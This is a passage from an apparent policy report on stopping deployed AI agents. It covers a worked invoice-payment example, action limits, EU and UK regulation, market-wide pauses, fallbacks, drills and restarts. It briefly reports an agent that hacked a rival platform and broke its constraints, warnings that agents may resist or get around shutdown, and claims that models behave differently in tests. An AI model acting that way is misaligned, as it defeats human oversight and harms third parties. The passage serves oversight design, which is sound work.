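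Firms could choose different thresholds so that they don't all stop together, but the thresholds would have to be far enough apart. Suppose the first of the twenty firms stops at a fall of 2.0%, the second at 2.1%, the third at 2.2% and so on. When the first firm stops, the fall grows to just over 2.1%, so the second firm stops. That takes the fall past 2.2%, and the chain continues until nobody is buying. If the thresholds are half a percentage point apart, the chain ends after the first firm. To space their thresholds this way, the firms would have to know one another's, but each has a good reason to keep its threshold secret, since a rival who knew it could push the price to that level.

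## Stopping deployed AI agents

A trading firm acts on the market through its orders, and it can ask an exchange to cancel them. An AI agent may act through a bank's payment system, an e-mail account and a supplier's website, so no single organization can cancel everything it has started. Some of those actions will continue after the model has stopped.

### What keeps running

Padala, in *Sovereign infrastructure AI agents handling capital*, describes a kill switch that stops a trading agent while the exchange keeps executing the agent's orders, and calls such a device a mere "process manager". Backups, which firms build so that their systems survive failures, can also help those systems survive a shutdown. A-Team Insight, a financial-technology publication, points out that a service running in several cloud regions may route its traffic around the disabled part, and its copies may restart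 elsewhere.

Suppose a company's agent has 400 supplier invoices to pay, averaging £5,000 each, and sends 20 payments a minute. After nearly 13 minutes, an employee notices that one supplier's bank details look wrong and halts the agent. By then, the bank has confirmed 240 payments. The agent has sent another 12 but received no reply, and 148 haven't started. The agent has also launched a second agent to update suppliers' bank details and scheduled a job to resend unanswered payments at 6 p.m.

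| What staff have to stop | What happens if they miss it | How they can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| The model's calls | The agent goes on choosing actions | Block its requests to the model |
| Its credentials | Any program that holds them can still pay | Revoke them at the bank |
| Jobs it has started | The 6 p.m. job resends 12 payments | Cancel them in the scheduler |
| Agents it has launched | The second agent goes on changing bank details | Keep a list of which agent launched which, and halt them all |
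| Half-done transactions | Nobody knows which of the 12 suppliers have their money | Ask the bank about each payment by its reference number |

Suppose nine of the 12 unanswered payments did go through. If staff block only the model's calls, the 6 p.m. job pays those nine suppliers twice, at a cost of £45,000. If someone reruns the batch on Monday, 249 suppliers are paid twice, at a cost of about £1.2 million. Either mistake could easily cost more than the wrong bank details.

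The end state is safe when every invoice is paid and recorded, unpaid with no payment pending, or assigned to a named person to check. Staff first block new actions everywhere, including in the scheduler and the second agent. They then ask the bank about the 12 unanswered payments, using a credential that can look up payments but not make them. If they have revoked the only credential, they can't do this. Last, they check the 240 confirmed payments for wrong bank details and ask the bank to recall any sent to the wrong account. A recall may fail if the recipient has already moved the money.

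Padala recommends much the same sequence: a halt state that prevents new actions from starting, a procedure for actions already under way, and a way to pass the halt to every component that has effects outside the system.

The company can make all this easier beforehand. If each payment carries a unique reference and the bank rejects repeats, the 6 p.m. job does no harm. The agent could also prepare payments in groups of 50 and release each group in one step, so that a halt between releases leaves no group partly released.

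### Limits on each action

The damage an agent does before a stop depends on its speed and on how long people take to react:

amount at risk = payments per minute × minutes until the stop × average payment

If the second agent had corrupted all the bank details and staff had taken six minutes to react, £600,000 would have gone to the wrong accounts. A daily limit of £100,000 on payments to recently changed accounts would have capped the loss at that amount, even if staff had taken all afternoon.

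Limits like this already exist for AI agents and are the equivalent of a broker's pre-trade checks. The American broker Robinhood lets customers' AI agents trade only in a separate account that the customer funds for this purpose, according to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026). Customers can also choose to review an action before the agent takes it. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) recommends giving an agent only the permissions its current task needs and checking its access to a tool before each use. Both the firm that deploys the agent and the platform that holds the account can apply such limits.

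A payment limit works because money is easy to count. The harm from a misleading e-mail or a deleted file has no such measure, and a limit on the number of e-mails would not stop one damaging message to an important customer. Firms would like a warning before the agent acts, and Barclays has built a research system that flags agents about to take a risky action (Mannix, 2026, *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue*). Such a system could trigger a stop before any harm occurs, but if harmful actions are rare, most of its alarms may be false.

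The older solution is to have a person approve every action. At half a minute each, a clerk would need three hours and 20 minutes to approve 400 payments that the agent could send in 20 minutes. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to approve everything agents do "is unlikely to be realistic". A company could ask for approval only when a payment is large or goes to a new account. If 15 of the 400 payments needed approval, the clerk would spend less than eight minutes on them. Such checks still depend on the clerk paying attention, and Reed and colleagues see a clear risk that people will come to approve whatever the AI suggests without checking it.

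### A stop for one agent or one firm

Several organizations can halt a single agent. Its owner can switch it off, the model's vendor can close the owner's account, and the platform it runs on can cut its network access. The business on the other side of a transaction can also refuse to deal with it. Some financial institutions have already restricted outside agents' automated access to customer accounts, according to Business Quarter. A bank that does this can stop a faulty agent even when its owner hasn't noticed anything wrong.

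To stop a specific agent, the bank has to know which agent sent a request, for whom and with what authority. For much the same reason, EU trading rules require firms to be able to identify the algorithm behind each order. The Singapore guidance recommends giving each agent its own credentials that expire and that the agent can't pass on. This is harder when an agent launches dozens of helpers that exist for only a few minutes.

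A stop can be partial. IBM's AGENTSAFE framework, as described by the Singapore AI Safety Institute, has a "containment ladder" that starts by slowing an agent's use of tools, then cuts off its access to sensitive resources, and ends with an irreversible kill switch. In the payments example, staff could revoke the agent's permission to pay but let it keep reading invoices while they investigate.

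The EU's AI Act makes some of this compulsory. Article 14 requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button and override or reverse its output. Article 26(5) requires users to suspend such a system when they have reason to think it may pose a risk, and Reed and colleagues interpret this duty as absolute.

Neither duty applies yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products to 2 August 2028, as Deployflow's *Governed AI Agents in DeFi* explains. Even after those dates, an agent that pays suppliers will probably fall outside the high-risk categories, which cover uses such as credit scoring.

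A duty to suspend can also discourage firms from looking for faults. Reed and colleagues observe that a firm that monitors rigorously collects evidence it must act on, while one that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance. The Act also requires firms to monitor, but they can do so more or less thoroughly.

### Would a stop have come in time?

In July 2026 *The Times* reported that, according to OpenAI, a rogue AI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself. Reed and colleagues cite the article as an example of an agent breaking free of its constraints. This was apparently the incident at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called that incident a "warning shot", according to The National (2026). OpenAI said preventing similar incidents would take sustained investment in the alignment and control of advanced systems.

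A stop triggered by signs of a break-in could not have prevented this one, because the agent would already have been inside another company's systems. It could only have limited what the agent did next. How much harm it could have prevented depends on the time between the first alarm and the last harmful step, which could be seconds or days. Preventing the break-in would have required an earlier control, such as blocking the agent from connecting to any site it did not need. That control would have limited each action without anyone having to notice a problem.

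By contrast, the faults that intermittently made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025 lasted for weeks. Firms had plenty of time to switch to something else, but an occasional drop in quality gave them little reason to. A kill switch is most useful when harm builds up over minutes or hours and somebody can see it happening, as at Knight Capital. Both conditions are often present with payment agents and often absent with agents that give advice.

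### Pausing many firms' agents

The third layer in markets is a halt that stops all participants at once. In the June speech, Breeden asked whether markets need a similar mechanism for AI, to "limit or stop trading market-wide if faulty AI models cause market meltdown". She presented this as a question for the Bank of England's simulations of trading agents, and has not announced any such mechanism. *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation* (Popowicz, 2026) reports that by the end of September the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, was calling for an AI kill switch without waiting for regulation. In *AI in capital markets*, the Dutch markets regulator, the AFM, says it wants to reassess whether market infrastructure still suits increasingly autonomous models.

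In trading, at least, exchanges can already halt all orders, whether or not AI produced them. To block only the agents running a faulty model, they would need to know which model produced each order. If many of those agents were buyers, blocking them could cause a shortage of buyers like the one in the flash crash of May 2010, so halting everyone may be safer, though less selective.

Outside trading, agents don't act through an exchange that could halt them. Model vendors and the cloud companies whose computers run the models are best placed to stop many agents at once. A-Team Insight reports that British MPs have proposed an amendment that would let ministers, as a last resort, order the shutdown of data centres or the AI systems they use or deploy.

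A pause across firms also needs a signal. Stock exchanges watch one public index. Agents have no equivalent, but regulators or vendors could build one by pooling firms' failure counts. In the earlier example, a shared fault spoils one task in 200 at each of 1,000 firms, too few for any one firm to notice. If the normal rate is half that, the firms' combined total rises from 500 bad results a day to 1,000. If ordinary errors are independent, the total normally varies by only about 22 from day to day, so the fault would be obvious on the first day.

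Firms would have to report failures that they may prefer not to record. British law does allow regulation of the vendors. The Treasury can designate a supplier as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system, and the supplier is then subject to annual reviews, scenario tests and incident exercises. Reed and colleagues expected major AI providers to be designated by the end of 2026. These duties concern the supplier's own resilience, so regulators would still need to ask for data on how customers' agents fail.

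### When the stop is worse than the fault

Withdrawing a widely used model halts every firm that depends on it, including those it was serving well. A kill switch at one trading firm has no such effect, because the firm's rivals keep trading. If the fault above spoils one task in 200, stopping the model prevents 1,000 bad results a day but also stops 199,000 good ones. Let p be the share of tasks that go wrong, H the harm from a bad result, and C the cost of leaving a good task undone. Stopping is worthwhile if

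p × H > (1 − p) × C

If p is one in 200, stopping the agent is worthwhile only when a bad result would do more than 199 times as much harm as an undone task. If delaying a task costs £1, stopping is clearly justified for an agent that could send £5,000 to the wrong account, but probably not for one that drafts polite replies to complaints. A vendor that withdraws the model for everyone will therefore be right for some customers and wrong for others, usually without knowing which. It could let customers choose in advance whether a serious fault should halt their agents automatically or only produce a warning.

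The cost C also rises with time and with the number of firms affected. One company can usually pay its suppliers a day late without much harm, but if a thousand companies pay late in the same week, some suppliers may be unable to pay their own staff. At the February 2026 meeting of the Bank of England's AI Consortium, some members worried about side effects of this kind, such as a kill switch for one system impeding payments across the financial system. Members also noted that agents may act too quickly for staff to follow the usual procedure of referring a problem to someone with the authority to stop the system. An automatic stop would be quicker, but it is also more likely to halt something essential before anyone has considered the consequences.

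A market halt is in one respect less disruptive than halting a company's payment agent, because it stops buyers and sellers together, whereas invoices keep arriving after the agent stops.

Models are sometimes withdrawn for reasons unrelated to accidents. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily prohibited the use of ChatGPT because of how it handled personal data. According to AI Agent Store's *Trading Weekly AI News* (2026), Anthropic began restoring access to its most capable models on 1 July 2026, after a US export-control episode had restricted them in mid-June. A firm whose agents depend on one model needs a plan for losing access to it for two weeks, even if the firm trusts the model completely.

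Unlike trading code, a capable agent may act on what it knows about its own controls. Singapore's government warns in its guidance that an agent may resist or get around a shutdown, and therefore recommends running kill switches on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot tamper with.

### Somewhere to fall back to

Breeden also asked whether regulated firms need "enhanced recovery options" for their core systems. She was talking about cyber attacks, but the options would also suit faulty agents. One is an arrangement for another institution to take over a bank's basic functions during a disruption, as in Ukraine's "Power Banking" programme, launched in 2022. She also suggested completely separate backup systems, or the ability to rebuild core systems quickly from scratch.

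The company with the payment agent could fall back on an older version of the model, another vendor's model, a simple program with fixed rules, or people. An older version may have the same fault. If many firms switch to the same vendor, they may overload it. Fixed rules can pay a regular supplier the usual amount but can't deal with a disputed invoice. People can deal with disputes if the company still employs anyone who knows how.

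Suppose the company receives 400 invoices a day, a clerk can pay 80, and only two clerks remain. They can pay 160 a day, so the company should decide in advance which suppliers to pay first. It could sensibly choose small firms that may run out of cash. If it were the only company in trouble, it could hire three temporary clerks to handle the rest, but probably not in a week when a thousand other companies were also trying to hire clerks.

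Going back to an older version also leaves the agent's past actions in place. According to the Singapore guidance, Google Cloud has called for "undo stacks", which bundle an agent's actions so that staff can reverse them as a unit. The actions need to be reversed in the right sequence. For example, if an agent has created a supplier record, placed an order and paid for it, staff should recover the payment and cancel the order before they delete the record, or they may lose track of who has the money.

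Under the guidance, whoever controls the environment an agent runs in is responsible for reversing the agent's effects. The company can restore its own supplier records, but it can't recall a payment without the bank's help, so it should find out beforehand what the bank will do and how quickly.

Staff should also restore the agent's memory to a point before the fault. If the wrong bank details came from a false message that the agent stored, an older model with the same memory will make the same mistake. A rollback is itself a change to a live system and can spread a fault, as it did when Knight Capital went back to the old code on servers that were working correctly. Staff should therefore try a rollback on one part of the system before applying it to the rest.

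### Drills and restarts

The five parts of the stop in the payments example can each fail separately. If each works 95% of the time and the failures are independent, all five work together only 77% of the time, so nearly one stop in four leaves something running. Even if each works 99% of the time, about one stop in twenty leaves something running. A company is unlikely to discover from a written plan how often its stop would fail.

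A useful drill measures the time from the alarm to the agent's last effect on the outside world, which may come hours after the agent has stopped. It should also have people do the agent's work for a day to find out whether they still can. Breeden cited evidence that some models behave differently in tests, so a firm should run some drills during real work, at a quiet time with little money at stake.

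A drill at one firm can't show what happens when a vendor withdraws a model from all its customers. Members of the Bank's consortium suggested wargaming for that kind of problem. In 2019, the US exchanges held a rehearsal that exposed conflicting plans for reopening the market. This suggests that vendors, banks and large customers would find similar surprises if they practised together.

Restarting an agent needs rules too. A market halt usually ends after a fixed time, whether or not anyone has found the cause, but an agent should stay off until staff have found the fault or removed the agent's ability to do harm. The person who decides when to restart it shouldn't be under pressure to clear the backlog.

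After repairing the agent, staff must check about 600 tasks and find no errors to be 95% confident that it now gets fewer than one task in 200 wrong. If they restart it with a tenth of the company's 400 daily payments, the check takes 15 working days. They could instead rerun 600 old invoices in a copy of the system with no connection to the bank. The agent would finish these in half an hour, though staff would still have to check the results. Old invoices won't reveal a fault that only new ones trigger, so the company should run both tests.

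When a vendor restores a model after a long withdrawal, the agents' speed can cause new problems. After five working days, 1,000 companies like this one would have up to 2 million payments waiting. If all their agents restarted on the same morning, at 20 payments a minute per company, they would send the whole backlog to the banks in 100 minutes. Exchanges use an auction to manage the rush of orders after a halt. For agents, the vendor could restore access to a few customers at a time, starting with those whose work is most urgent, but it would need to know what they use the model for.
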